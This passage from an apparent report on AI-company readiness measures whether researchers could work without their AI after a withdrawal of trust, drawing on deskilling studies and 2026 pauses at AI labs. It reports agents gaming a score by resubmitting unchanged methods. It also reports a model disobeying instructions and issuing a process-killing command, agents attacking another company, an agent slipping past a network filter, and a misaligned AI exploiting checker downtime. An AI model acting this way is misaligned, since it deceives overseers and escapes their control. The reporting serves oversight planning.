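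Replication is a better test of quality than grading, though it takes longer. Someone who did not do the original work repeats it from the notes and sees whether the result holds. The company should not expect every result to pass. One attempt to reproduce 204 papers from the journal *Science*, using whatever data and code the authors supplied, succeeded for only 26%. A researcher who tried to rebuild 255 machine-learning papers from their text alone succeeded for 63.5%. If six of ten unaided results held up, the company would need to know the rate for its earlier results to interpret that figure.

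An organization needs a baseline to tell whether its researchers have lost skill, ideally one from before they relied on AI. Suppose a team completed six of ten test tasks to a set standard in 2024 without AI. In 2026 it completes nine of ten similar tasks with AI and five without. The team now completes four fewer tasks without AI than with it, but only one fewer than it did in 2024, and with ten tasks that drop of one could easily be chance. If the organization had only the 2026 figures, it might conclude that its researchers had lost much of their skill, when most of the four-task gap is the AI's contribution.

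Probably few companies ran such a test in 2024. The rest might reconstruct a baseline from old code, logs and project schedules. But these come from projects somebody thought worth finishing and recording, so the baseline would probably make past work look better than it was.

### Comparing AI methods with human ideas

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave automated researchers and people the same alignment problems. Each problem was to train a small model out of a particular fault, such as deception or telling users what they want to hear. They scored each method by the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result. They averaged this share over several benchmarks in a way that gave a method zero unless it improved every one. A method also scored zero if it damaged the model's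 general abilities.

Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They proposed a method, saw its score and tried again. Twenty-eight human researchers, with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, wrote 30 proposals covering seven of the ten faults. They had up to eight hours per proposal, and a second expert reviewed each one. Chen and colleagues then implemented the proposals themselves, training the model three times for each.

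The best AI method beat the best human proposal on all seven faults, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead. Chen and colleagues say they do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers never saw a score and could not revise their ideas.

The AI's result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods. If all 150 were equally good and random variation had a standard deviation of three points, the highest score would be about eight points too high on average. Under the same assumptions, the best of about four human proposals per fault would be only about three points too high. Some agents exploited this random variation by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a higher score. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and 26 of those involved this kind of resubmission.

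They conclude that people could choose or build the benchmarks, AI could search for promising methods on a scale that people cannot match, and people could then refine what it found.

The study is even weaker evidence about fallback capacity. The participants did not work unaided, since they could use AI assistants to search for papers and write up their proposals. They also did not have to write code, run experiments or find out why a training run had failed, which the eight researchers would have to do after withdrawing trust. The faults all had benchmarks, which much alignment research lacks. Chen and colleagues add that researchers at leading AI companies might have produced stronger ideas.

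A fairer comparison would give both sides the same time, number of attempts and feedback. Each side would choose its best method, and the organizers would score that method again on a benchmark that neither side had seen. The organizers could also borrow a rule from the study, which required the agents to describe each method in a short paper before they saw any result and did not let them change the paper afterward. This rule would prevent the unaided teams from quietly adjusting their question to suit their results.

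### Choosing what to research

Choices about which research to do can't be scored against known correct answers. Ebadian and colleagues compared original designs with altered copies because two independently proposed experiments differ in so many ways that it is hard to establish which is sounder. Whether a sound experiment is worth running is even harder to judge, because if the company runs one proposal and drops the other, it never learns what the other would have found.

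Quick judgments of how promising a method is can mislead. Chen and colleagues ran their agents on two faults with an AI judge that rejected any method it considered too predictable. Judges rated the winning methods from these runs much more novel than those from the ordinary runs. In a separate audit of the trained models' behavior, the more novel method did far better on one fault but worse on the other. Queen and colleagues cite earlier findings that ideas from AI models seemed more novel when first proposed but lost some of that novelty once someone carried them out.

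It is unclear how much human choice currently adds. Chen and colleagues gave 30 AI runs a human proposal as a starting point and let another 30 choose their own direction, and the two groups did about equally well. But Queen and colleagues found that their system did better on a protein-prediction task when an expert chose the hypotheses than when it worked alone. In both studies, people had already chosen the problem and the measure of success. Neither study tested whether people could make those larger choices without AI, as a research group would have to do after a withdrawal.

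A company could record researchers' unaided choices now and judge them later. For example, each researcher could rank the same ten proposals without AI and write down the probability that each result would change a decision within a year. The organizers would lock the answers away, and the company would run the three most popular proposals plus two drawn at random from the rest. Without the random two, nobody would find out whether the researchers had rejected something valuable. A year later, people who had not seen the rankings would decide which results had changed anything.

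The organizers could score each forecast by the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, so lower scores are better. A researcher who gave an experiment an 80% chance of changing a decision would score 0.04 if it did and 0.64 if it did not. Someone who answered 50% every time would always score 0.25. With five experiments a year, it would take several years to tell a good forecaster from a lucky one. Whether a decision changed is also an imperfect measure of an experiment's value, since a company can ignore an important result or act on a mistaken one.

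Delayed judgments would therefore come too late for the company to learn whether it is ready this year, but some parts of choosing can be tested sooner. The pairs of designs test whether a researcher can recognize an experiment that could not answer its question. After a real withdrawal, the first choice would be which old conclusions to recheck. The organizers could ask each team to rank the twelve conclusions in the order they would recheck them, then see whether the ones the release depends on came first.

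### When tasks change faster than baselines

Comparing people with an earlier baseline assumes that the work has stayed roughly the same, but AI research changes quickly. A researcher in 2024 might have run a few experiments a week by hand, while one in 2026 directs agents that run hundreds. If the 2026 researcher does worse on the 2024 tasks, she may have lost a skill that her job no longer requires. Tests also become outdated, and Chen and colleagues note that benchmarks need replacing as models improve and the tasks become too easy for them.

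The organizers could change the test gradually by keeping a third of the tasks from the previous exercise, hidden from the participants in between, and replacing the rest. If people did as well as before on the repeated tasks but worse on the new ones, the new ones would probably be harder. To test how well people find errors, the company could plant the same kinds of flaw, such as a reversed sign, at the same level of difficulty in current reports.

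A team that keeps its AI and does the same tasks can help too, because its result also reflects how hard this year's tasks are. But its AI will have improved since the last exercise, so a wider gap between the two teams might mean only that the AI got better while the people without it stayed the same.

A company can judge its readiness without a baseline of what its people could do in 2024. It needs to know whether they can do what today's release requires, such as finding 90% of serious errors with no more than 20% false alarms. The baseline is needed to explain a poor result. If people were once good enough, practice might restore the skill, but if they never were, the company may have to teach it from the beginning or hire someone who has it.

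This reply works well for finding errors, where the company can state a standard in numbers, but less well for choosing research, where nobody knows what score would be good enough. Some tasks, such as running the pipeline that the eight researchers' AI built, also have no history of humans doing them, so the first exercise has to serve as the baseline.

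## How to measure the time needed to rebuild human capacity

A first exercise shows how well people work without the AI today. After a real withdrawal of trust they would improve with practice, and the company would need to know how fast. It would need more than one number, because a team reaches different milestones at very different times. For example, the eight researchers might stop using their AI within two weeks but still be unable to test a new model properly months later.

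Companies that run online services often track mean time to recovery, the average time they take to end an outage. *Incident Metrics in SRE*, a report by Davidovič published by Google, uses simulated incidents to show that this average is a poor basis for making decisions or tracking trends. A company that had withdrawn trust from an AI only once or twice would also have very few recovery times to average.

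### Five clocks

A company could time five things separately. In this invented example, the first clock starts when someone finds the missing runs, and the other four start when the company decides to withdraw trust.

| Clock | Stops when | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | A named executive withdraws trust in writing | 3 days |
| End of reliance | The AI's jobs have ended and no current decision depends on its unchecked work | 2 weeks |
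| First sound result | Someone else has successfully repeated an unaided experiment | 7 weeks |
| Minimum acceptable rate | The team has produced two sound experiments a month for two months in a row | 5 months |
| Earlier human rate | The team has produced four sound experiments a month for two months in a row | 9 months |

The minimum comes from the release schedule, since the team needs four more experiments in the next eight weeks. Five months is far too long, so the company would have to postpone the release or get help. The rule requires two months in a row because one good month could be luck.

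The first two clocks mostly measure how long management takes to act. If an executive spent six weeks asking for more evidence, the team would keep relying on a suspect AI during that time, and more practice by the researchers would not shorten the delay. A company that started timing only once the decision was made would leave this delay out of its measurement.

The last clock measures people's work without agents against what they achieved before they had agents, because they may never match what they achieve with them. For work that nobody ever did without agents, the company should leave that entry blank.

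The monthly results behind the table form a recovery curve:

| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments finished | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Experiments that held up | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Before it had agents, the team finished about five experiments a month, and four of them held up when repeated. Judged only by how many it finished, the team was back to normal after four months. But only three of the ten experiments it finished in the third and fourth months held up, and the company might have based a release on the other seven.

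Reporting only quality could also mislead a company, because a team that finished one careful experiment in nine months would have a perfect record but be too slow to support a release. The company should report both rows, along with how many people did the work, because borrowing staff from another team can speed up a recovery.

### A company that dropped its accounting software

One detailed account of such a recovery comes from accounting. For *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018), Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues interviewed staff at a Finnish company with almost 1,000 employees. Its accountants kept the books for other businesses. The paper describes the company as an IT services company, while *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), a longer study of the same case, calls it an accounting firm.

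Part of their job was to calculate how much value a client's buildings, machines and vehicles lost each year. This is difficult in Finland because a business may report one figure in its accounts and another to the tax office, and someone has to track the difference. For years, specialized software had done the calculations and produced the finished tax forms. In 2015, management replaced it with a general accounting system that could not do this. Nobody distrusted the old software, but management wanted all its departments to use the same system.

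Before the change, the accountants asked for features they wanted in the new system, but they could not ask for everything they needed because they did not know everything the old software did. The company left out what someone had called a "luxury feature", which turned out to be the step that allocated the differences between the two sets of figures. Nobody did this step by hand, because nobody realized it was needed. Some months later, clients and the tax office began to ask why the balance sheets did not match. According to Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, two years of allocations were missing.

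One of the accountants had forgotten how to do the work without the software, and another had never done it that way. The company had relied on a third employee to attend outside training and keep everyone else up to date, but that employee disliked the decision to drop the software and left soon afterward.

To recover, the accountants studied the tax rules and the old software's manual. They could still open past client records in the old software, so they compared its figures with their own and copied its forms into spreadsheets to work out how it had calculated its results. They solved difficult cases together and wrote instructions for the next person. The company sent them on courses, which were compulsory this time, and hired consultants from the firm that made the old software. The consultants traced the missing allocations and produced correct tax reports.

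*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* reports that skills were clearly improving by mid-2017, about two years after the change. This is based on interviews, not tests of the accountants, and only four of the people interviewed had experienced the loss of skill themselves. The accountants had not fully regained their speed. One who used to do this work on the side said it now took up most of her time.

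The company would have scored well on a measure of recovery time based only on output, because its accountants kept producing figures throughout. The errors came to light when outsiders complained. An alignment team has no equivalent of a tax office to check its conclusions, so similar errors might go unnoticed for longer.

The accountants could also check their work against the old software's results, because the company had dropped the software for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. The eight researchers would have stopped trusting their AI, so although they could still study its past work, matching that work would not show that they were right.

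### How much skill to hold in reserve

People who start retraining after a withdrawal still have to make decisions before the training helps. Gan and Gan calculate how much skill an organization needs at the start to get through that time, using two quantities. The survival rate, q, is the share of a skill that remains after one period without practice or training. The training lag, L, is the number of periods before new training adds usable skill.

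Suppose a team has K units of skill when it withdraws trust, and its work requires at least R units. After one period it has qK, after two it has q²K, and so on. New training first counts after L periods, so existing skill must cover the decision the team makes immediately and those it makes after 1, 2 and up to L − 1 periods. Skill is lowest at the last of these, when the team has q^(L−1) × K. This must be at least R, which gives:

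K ≥ R × q^−(L−1)

If the team keeps 90% of its skill each period and new training takes four periods to count, then q is 0.9 and L is 4. The starting stock must be at least 1/0.9³, or 1.372 times the required level. The table sets the required level at 1:

| Starting skill | At once | After 1 period | After 2 periods | After 3 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.900 | 0.810 | 0.729 |
| 1.372 | 1.372 | 1.235 | 1.111 | 1.000 |
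| 1.125, with 0.2 arriving after 2 periods | 1.125 | 1.012 | 1.111 | 1.000 |

A team that starts with exactly enough skill is below the requirement one period later. The last row shows the effect of training already under way. If trainees who started earlier will add 0.2 units after two periods, the team needs only 1.125 units at the start.

The size the team needs at the start also depends on when the trainees arrive. If the same 0.2 came one period later, the team would need to start with 1.235 units, because it would have to get through the second period without help. Even a much larger group arriving that late would not lower this figure. If enough trainees finished every period to replace the 10% that the team lost, it could start with exactly 1 unit.

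Gan and Gan measure skill by how much training adds to the square of d′, the score for telling flawed work from sound work. On their scale, finding 90% of errors with 5% false alarms requires 8.31 units. With the same q and L, a team would need to start with 11.4 units, enough to find about 96% of errors, to still have 8.31 three periods later, just before new training began to help. If it started with only 8.31, it would be finding about 81% of errors by then.

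The 10% loss and the lag of four periods are made-up values, and a period could be a week or a quarter. The formula assumes that people gain nothing from doing the work by hand while they wait. That is probably too pessimistic for research, because the eight researchers would practice some skills every day after they stopped using their AI. The assumption is more realistic for skills they rarely need, such as recovering a training run that has failed in an unusual way.

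People leaving would lower the survival rate, but a small team would lose skill in large jumps rather than 10% at a time. If only two people could run experiments by hand and one resigned, the company would lose half of that capacity at once. A company with a team this small should plan separately for either person leaving.

### Why better checkers can leave weaker reserves

The formula gives the reserve a team needs, but an organization may choose to hold much less, as in Gan and Gan's simulation of three checkers of different quality. The simulation also follows the organizations after the checker fails, when they start rebuilding at once. The table gives the share of errors each one finds:

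| Checker | While it works | When it fails | After 1 period | After 5 periods | After 10 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 86.8% | 75.0% | 75.6% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 91.1% | 50.0% | 56.7% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 99.3% | 21.5% | 36.2% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

The organization with the best checker starts out worst, but after ten periods it is only about six points behind the leader. Its recovery time depends on the standard it must meet. It reaches the standard of finding half of all errors between the first and fifth periods, but needs more than five periods to reach 70%. The organization with the least informative checker meets both standards from the beginning.

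The improvement is fast partly because of the chosen parameters. In the simulation, training takes effect after one period, rather than four as in the worked example, although skill fades faster, by 15% a period. With a four-period lag, an organization that started from the same place would keep finding only about a fifth of errors until its new training took effect.

A better checker leaves fewer errors for practiced people to catch. The risk of losing the checker adds little reason to practice, because a working checker has only a 3% chance of failing in the next period. Practice is also expensive, because people do by hand what the automated system would do faster, so an organization cuts most of its practice before it cuts the cheapest training. The organization with the least informative checker keeps all the routine practice that the model allows, the one with the intermediate checker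 keeps 31% of it, and the one with the best checker keeps none.

*Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a different model, in which less skilled workers matter only when the AI fails. Keeping them in practice reduces the firm's output somewhat now and raises wages later, so the firm gives them less practice as the AI becomes more reliable. Making the AI more capable when it works does not reduce practice in that model, but it does in the simulation, because people there also help to find errors while the checker is working. An AI company that made its systems both more capable and more reliable could therefore have two reasons to let its researchers practice less.

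Neither model has been fitted to an AI company, and the simulation makes several assumptions that might not hold in one. It assumes that people and the checker supply independent evidence, which they would not do if reviewers had learned from the AI what to look for. It assumes that errors are as common during an interruption as at other times. It also assumes that everyone knows when the interruption has begun, but the eight researchers may have relied on a faulty AI for months.

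The simulated errors are also accidental. The organization with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors on average across good and bad periods, compared with 15.0% for the one with the least informative checker. But at the moment the best checker fails after working for a long time, that organization misses 78.5% of errors, and Gan and Gan point out that an attacker would choose that moment. If a misaligned AI could tell when the company's checker was down, a low average miss rate would give the company little protection.

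### What a two-week exercise can show about a six-month recovery

The simulation shows ten periods of recovery, while a two-week exercise shows only the beginning. Suppose a team works at 20% of its earlier human rate when the exercise starts and at 30% when it ends. The time it would need to reach 80% depends on the shape of the rest of the curve:

| Assumed shape | Time to reach 80% |
|---|---|
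| The same gain every week | 12 weeks |
| The remaining gap shrinks by the same proportion every week | 21 weeks |
| Progress speeds up, then slows near the top | 10 weeks |
| Progress levels off at half the earlier rate | Never |

All four fit the two weeks of results exactly, so the exercise cannot tell the company which one to expect.

*The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) proposes a model with the third shape. In this model, when people do all the work themselves, a group's skill H, on a scale from 0 to 1, grows at a rate of α(H + 0.01)(1 − H), where α sets the speed of learning. Learning is slow at first because people have little to build on, and it slows again near full skill because they have little left to learn. By this equation, a team that starts at 10% of its full skill takes about two and a half times as long to reach 80% as a team that starts at 50%. In an exercise,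 the weaker team might make so little progress that the company wrongly concludes it could never recover.

Park and colleagues also argue that once people have lost nearly all their skill, removing the AI may not restore it on any practical timescale. This seems too strong for a team that does everything by hand. Under their own equation, such a team starting at 1% skill would still recover, though it would take about four times as long as one starting at 50%. They fitted the model mainly to evidence of declining performance, such as falling school mathematics scores, and they call their support for its recovery predictions preliminary. The model is a good reason not to extend a short recovery curve in a straight line, but it is not a forecast for an AI company.

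A short exercise can overestimate or underestimate the time needed to rebuild capacity. Researchers might spend the first three days finding passwords, which would make them look slower than they would be a month later. Those who once knew the work might relearn the easy parts quickly, then get stuck on the rest after the exercise has ended. They would also start with code that the AI had maintained until just before the exercise. In a real six-month withdrawal, they would eventually have to change that code, and a short exercise would not test whether they could.

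If a team has not met the standard when the two-week exercise ends, the organizers should record its recovery time as more than two weeks. Leaving unfinished recoveries out of an average would make the company appear to recover faster than it does, because the average would exclude its slowest teams.

Records of how long past trainees took to become competent give another estimate. Gan and Gan suggest using this time as the training lag and consider it a cautious choice, since trainees usually start to contribute before they are fully competent. It might not be cautious enough after a withdrawal of trust, because recent trainees may have learned with an AI's help and earlier ones may have learned from colleagues who have since left. If the company would have to hire the trainees first, it should add the hiring time.

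Repeated tests can show how quickly skill fades. If people score 2.46 units in one test and 1.61 four periods later, with no practice or training in between, they have kept about 66%, so q is about 0.9, the fourth root of 0.66. When people have practiced in between, Gan and Gan would use regression, a statistical method that can separate what survived from what the practice added. This requires records of what people did by hand, because job titles and course attendance are weak evidence of practice.

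These estimates need a lot of data. With 100 flawed and 100 sound cases, a test at this level of skill has a standard error of about 0.8 units, nearly as large as the drop from 2.46 to 1.61. If the company uses regression, chance errors in the earlier score also make skill seem to fade faster than it does. Gan and Gan split each test into two halves and use one half's score to correct for chance errors in the other's. The company could also combine results from many people.

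A company can observe the later part of the curve only if someone works without AI for months. It could ask two researchers to do this for half a year while the rest of the group works as usual. Two people would not represent everyone, especially if they volunteered, but they would show whether progress continued after the first few weeks and which problems appeared only later.

Suppose that during a two-week exercise, nobody on the eight-person team could find out why a training run had failed. Old records show that new engineers took four months to learn this, and hiring one takes two. Recovery would therefore take more than two weeks, and the company should plan for at least six months if it has to hire. If skill faded by 10% a month, a team would need to start with about 1.7 times the required level to manage on its own for six months. This team has almost none, so until the new engineer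 is ready, the company would have to get outside help or postpone any decision that depends on a training run.

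## What has happened when AI was taken away

The last calculation used an invented figure for the loss of skill, 10% a month. Better figures must come from cases where people lost an AI and someone recorded how they managed. Some such cases exist, but the most careful measurements come from medicine, aviation and ordinary programming. The cases closest to AI research are several pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, and neither company seems to have reported what its researchers could do without AI. No AI company seems to have published a withdrawal exercise either.

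### Doctors, pilots and programmers

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel for adenomas, small growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that had started using an AI to point out suspicious spots. The doctors still did some examinations without it. They found an adenoma in 28.4% of unaided examinations in the three months before the AI arrived, and in 22.4% in the three months after.

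There were 1,443 unaided examinations in total, so chance probably does not explain the fall, although its true size could be from about 1.5 to 10.5 percentage points. But the study was observational, the two periods had different patients, and the clinics were busier in the second. The detection rate is also a cruder measure than d′, because nobody knows how many patients had an adenoma to find. If a smaller share of the later patients had one, the rate would have fallen even if the doctors were just as skilled.

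Still, these were experienced doctors, and the fall appeared within months. An AI company should therefore test its senior researchers as well as its new ones.

An older experiment suggests that pilots who rely on automation lose thinking skills before hand-flying skills. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. Most could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they rarely practiced. They had more trouble with mental tasks that automation usually handled, such as tracking the plane's position without a map display or noticing a failed instrument.

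The experiment tested only sixteen pilots and did not compare them with their own earlier performance, so it cannot show how much skill each had lost. Nobody has tested whether research skills fade in the same order. If they do, the eight researchers might still write code comfortably but have little idea what their pipeline was doing at any given moment. A test that asked them only to write a short program would not detect this.

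The doctors and pilots had learned their jobs before they relied on automation. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied people learning something new with an AI's help. Tamkin works at Anthropic, and Shen did the research in the company's fellowship program.

Fifty-two programmers had up to 35 minutes to do two short tasks using Trio, ready-made code for writing programs that do several things at once. Half could use an AI assistant that was able to write a complete, correct solution to both tasks. All of them then took a 14-question quiz without AI on finding bugs, reading code and understanding the ideas behind Trio.

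The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the group without it (InfoQ, 2026). The gap was largest on the questions about finding bugs. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Some people spent more than 30% of the available time writing questions to the assistant. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because its members ran into errors and had to fix them.

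They also watched recordings of every session and sorted the ways people used the assistant into six patterns:

| How people used the AI | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began by asking questions, then had it write the code | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Relied on it repeatedly to find and fix errors | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 22 minutes | 65% |
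| Asked for code together with an explanation | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 24 minutes | 86% |

People who asked for explanations learned about as much as those who had no AI, so a company might preserve some skill by changing how its researchers use AI every day. This evidence is only suggestive, because the 26 people were split among six patterns of AI use, with about four in each. They also chose their own patterns, and those who asked for explanations may have been better programmers from the start.

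The trial tested people immediately after a single short session, so it cannot show what happens over a year. More than half of the participants had been writing code for at least seven years, although InfoQ calls them mostly junior. The 24% score is the worrying result for an AI company, because a researcher who joined in 2026 and had an agent fix every error might never learn to debug. The eight researchers would need to debug as soon as they withdrew trust from their AI.

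### Planned days without AI

Unlike these studies, *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) took AI away from people during their ordinary work, for four working days. The researchers at KAIST, a South Korean university, recruited eleven heavy users of AI chatbots and later excluded one for breaking the rules. Six of the remaining ten were students, and the others included a junior developer, a DJ and an English teacher.

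Participants agreed to avoid chatbots, and anyone who found this hard could install blocking software. Whenever they felt the urge to use a chatbot, they wrote a diary entry about what they were doing and how they felt. Each gave an interview of about an hour at the end. The study collected 200 diary entries, exactly the minimum required of ten people writing at least five a day for four days. The total is therefore a poor measure of how often they missed AI.

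The participants' descriptions are more useful. Some participants postponed tasks, and one student admitted that, now that the study was over, she would have to start on the things she had put off. Another gave up organizing information, which she would usually have asked a chatbot to do. People also accepted lower standards. One graduate student, who usually had ChatGPT correct her English before she wrote to her professor, decided that it did not have to be perfect that week. Participants often underestimated how long a task would take without AI, and some rearranged their schedules or worked overtime.

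A research team that did all of this during a withdrawal exercise might report that it had coped well, especially if the exercise was short enough for people to wait for the AI to come back. If people misjudge how long an ordinary task takes without AI, a company should not rely on its researchers' guesses about how long recovery would take.

Participants were reluctant to ask other people for help because they thought it would be a burden. One preferred to switch to a different chatbot. But when the study pushed them to ask a person, two found the help better than what they got from AI. An AI company might see the same reluctance, especially if its researchers are used to taking technical problems to agents.

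The study cannot show whether the participants had lost any skill, because it did not test their abilities or grade their work. All ten believed that AI had held back their skills, and the developer called himself "a developer who can't even catch a bug". But Oh and colleagues argue that the difficulties should not count as a loss of skill, because the participants had arranged their work around instant help and then lost it.

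The sample probably makes life without AI look easier than it is. One undergraduate said she would not have taken part in a week when she had a coding assignment, because she had never done one without ChatGPT. The study therefore missed the task she was least able to do without AI. METR's trial lost developers for a similar reason.

Atlassian's *AI Play/Pause Days* describes a shorter version, in which about 120 of its people used AI as much as possible for one day and then went without it the next. On the second day, more than 80% felt the urge to ask an AI, and nearly one in four reached for it without thinking. A company that trusted its researchers to avoid AI voluntarily during an exercise would probably have many such slips.

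Most of Atlassian's other figures describe opinions. Afterward, 92% of participants felt more confident about when not to use AI, and 89% said their team had a clearer shared understanding of when to use it. Nearly half of the reflections written on the AI day mentioned the effort of checking and correcting the AI's output. Atlassian sells an AI assistant and published these results in a guide where it encourages other teams to repeat the experiment. It does not report how much work people finished on either day, or how good the work was.

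The order of the days is another problem, because people could have used AI on the first day to finish anything urgent before the day without it. Atlassian's guide also lets teams use AI on the second day if avoiding it would block necessary work. This exception is sensible for a team that wants to improve its habits, but it would hide the failures that a withdrawal exercise is meant to find.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

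On April 1, 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, then lifted the ban about four weeks later. Programmers in Italy lost the tool almost without warning while those in nearby countries still had it, so economists could compare the two groups.

The study measured public work on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and estimated the ban's effect with a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose activity falls by 10% in Italy and by 4% in France over the same days. The method treats the 4% fall as what would probably have happened in Italy without the ban, and attributes the remaining six percentage points to the ban. This works only if activity in the two countries would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

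Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) reported the first results in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*. They found that Italian programmers who belonged to an organization were about 50% less likely to publish a release, a finished version of a program, on the first two working days of the ban, but were back to normal over the next three. The use of tools for bypassing censorship also rose, which led the researchers to suggest that people had spent the missing time finding ways around the ban.

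However, only about 2.4% of these programmers published a release on a normal day, so a 50% fall means that roughly one programmer in 80 did not publish a release they otherwise would have. With so few releases to measure, the true fall could have been anywhere from about 10% to 90%. The other measures of output showed no clear change, and programmers without an organization seemed unaffected.

A year later, the same two economists replaced this paper with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). It covered more than 36,000 users instead of about 8,000, added Spain to the comparison and measured output more broadly. Over the first four working days, the ban had no clear effect on overall output, but Italian programmers became about a third less likely to close an issue (a reported bug or a request) on a given day. The earlier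 paper's 50% fall is no longer among the main results.

The new version also found that less experienced programmers did better without ChatGPT. They were about 10% more likely to produce something on the first two working days, and project owners accepted more of the changes they proposed. Kreitmeir and Raschky suspect that ChatGPT had been giving these programmers code with errors they could not recognize, and cite a test in which 52% of its answers to programming questions were wrong. They admit that ChatGPT might just have been a distraction.

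*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) studied the same ban over a longer period and reached a different conclusion. It followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the four-week ban to four weeks after it. Losing ChatGPT reduced productivity by 6.4%, with the largest drop among less experienced programmers.

| | Period without ChatGPT | Main result |
|---|---|---|
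| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 version | First two working days | Releases fell by about 50% among programmers in organizations |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 version | First four working days | No clear overall effect, but programmers closed fewer issues |
| Bonabi and colleagues | Four weeks | Productivity fell by 6.4% |

Bonabi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the length of the studies. Programmers design, write, test and revise code over weeks, so four days may be too short to see a loss. This is plausible, and another reason to doubt one-day exercises. But the studies also compared Italy with different countries and measured output differently, so length may not explain all of the disagreement.

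Bonabi and colleagues also report that the ban reduced skill acquisition by 8.4%, which seems to contradict Shen and Tamkin's trial with Trio. The results probably differ because the studies measured different things. Bonabi and colleagues counted how often people started using new programming languages, which someone can do by having ChatGPT write the code. Shen and Tamkin tested what people understood once the AI was gone. A company that judged its researchers' skills by the variety of work they completed with AI could also overestimate what they can do without it.

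The ban removed only ChatGPT. Italian programmers could still use Copilot, an AI tool for completing code, and the chatbots Claude and Bard, and many could get around the ban. ChatGPT was also much less capable in 2023 than the agents AI companies use now. Losing those agents would probably reduce output by far more than 6.4%, although the effect of the ban isn't enough to estimate how much more.

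Service outages are even weaker evidence. When Microsoft's Copilot assistant went down in November 2026, the published figures mostly covered which other AI tools people turned to. An outage usually ends by itself, so waiting is often the best response. The eight researchers could not plan on waiting after they withdrew trust, because nobody could promise that the AI would become trustworthy by the end of the week.

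### Pauses at OpenAI

AI companies have stopped some of their own systems over safety or security concerns. These cases are closer to a withdrawal of trust than outages or bans are, but a company can stop training or testing a model without taking AI help away from its researchers.

| Pause in 2026 | What stopped | AI help that researchers lost |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, before July 20 | Internal use of one long-running model | That model |
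| OpenAI, August | Some training, and many jobs involving its Astra model | Unclear |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Those models, for up to 11 days |
| Anthropic, April | Changes to its training environments | None reported |
| Anthropic, summer | Some security tests and higher-risk training environments | None reported |

The first of these involved the model that disobeyed instructions by posting its results to a public contest. OpenAI had given it to a limited number of staff, so few people can have depended on it, and they presumably went back to other models. OpenAI does not report how they managed without it or how long the pause lasted.

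OpenAI's account is more informative about how a company decides to use a model again. OpenAI recreated some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved and ran it again with new safeguards. These caught considerably more of the misbehavior than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop on that machine, but the command timed out. It was only by luck that this did no harm, so a company might reasonably judge such a case by what the model tried to do.

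OpenAI also warns that a replay does not always reproduce the original behavior. The company restored limited access several weeks before its July report, and by the time the report came out it had seen no serious attempts to get around the safeguards. All of this testing was about the model, and nobody tested whether staff could have carried on without it. OpenAI could have learned from such a test how long it could manage with the model switched off.

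In August, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. The company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for slowing down: OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, and there was early evidence that Astra might have reached OpenAI's critical level of ability in cyberattacks. Many jobs that involved Astra could not resume until OpenAI had moved them to more secure systems. The restrictions affected research, but it is not clear how much AI help the researchers lost.

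The September pause came closest to a real withdrawal. According to Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), an agent in a training run on September 20 was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in OpenAI's network filter and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's argument that the run was safe assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded.

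OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)". Inference means running a finished or partly trained model to get answers from it, and tools let the model do things like write and run code. An AI researcher needs both to do experiments.

The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that it resumed training and internal inference on October 1. Researchers may have been without these models for less than 11 days, since OpenAI stopped the one run first and decided on the wider pause later. (NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to September 2, but September 20 fits the 11 days better.)

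The pause applied only to the most capable models. Researchers could presumably still use older ones, in which case the pause would show how well they work with those models rather than without AI. Even so, it would be useful to know whether they finished fewer experiments, which tasks they put off and whether the quality of their work suffered. OpenAI already tracks how many hours its agents work and how often they succeed, so it probably has some of the records needed to find out.

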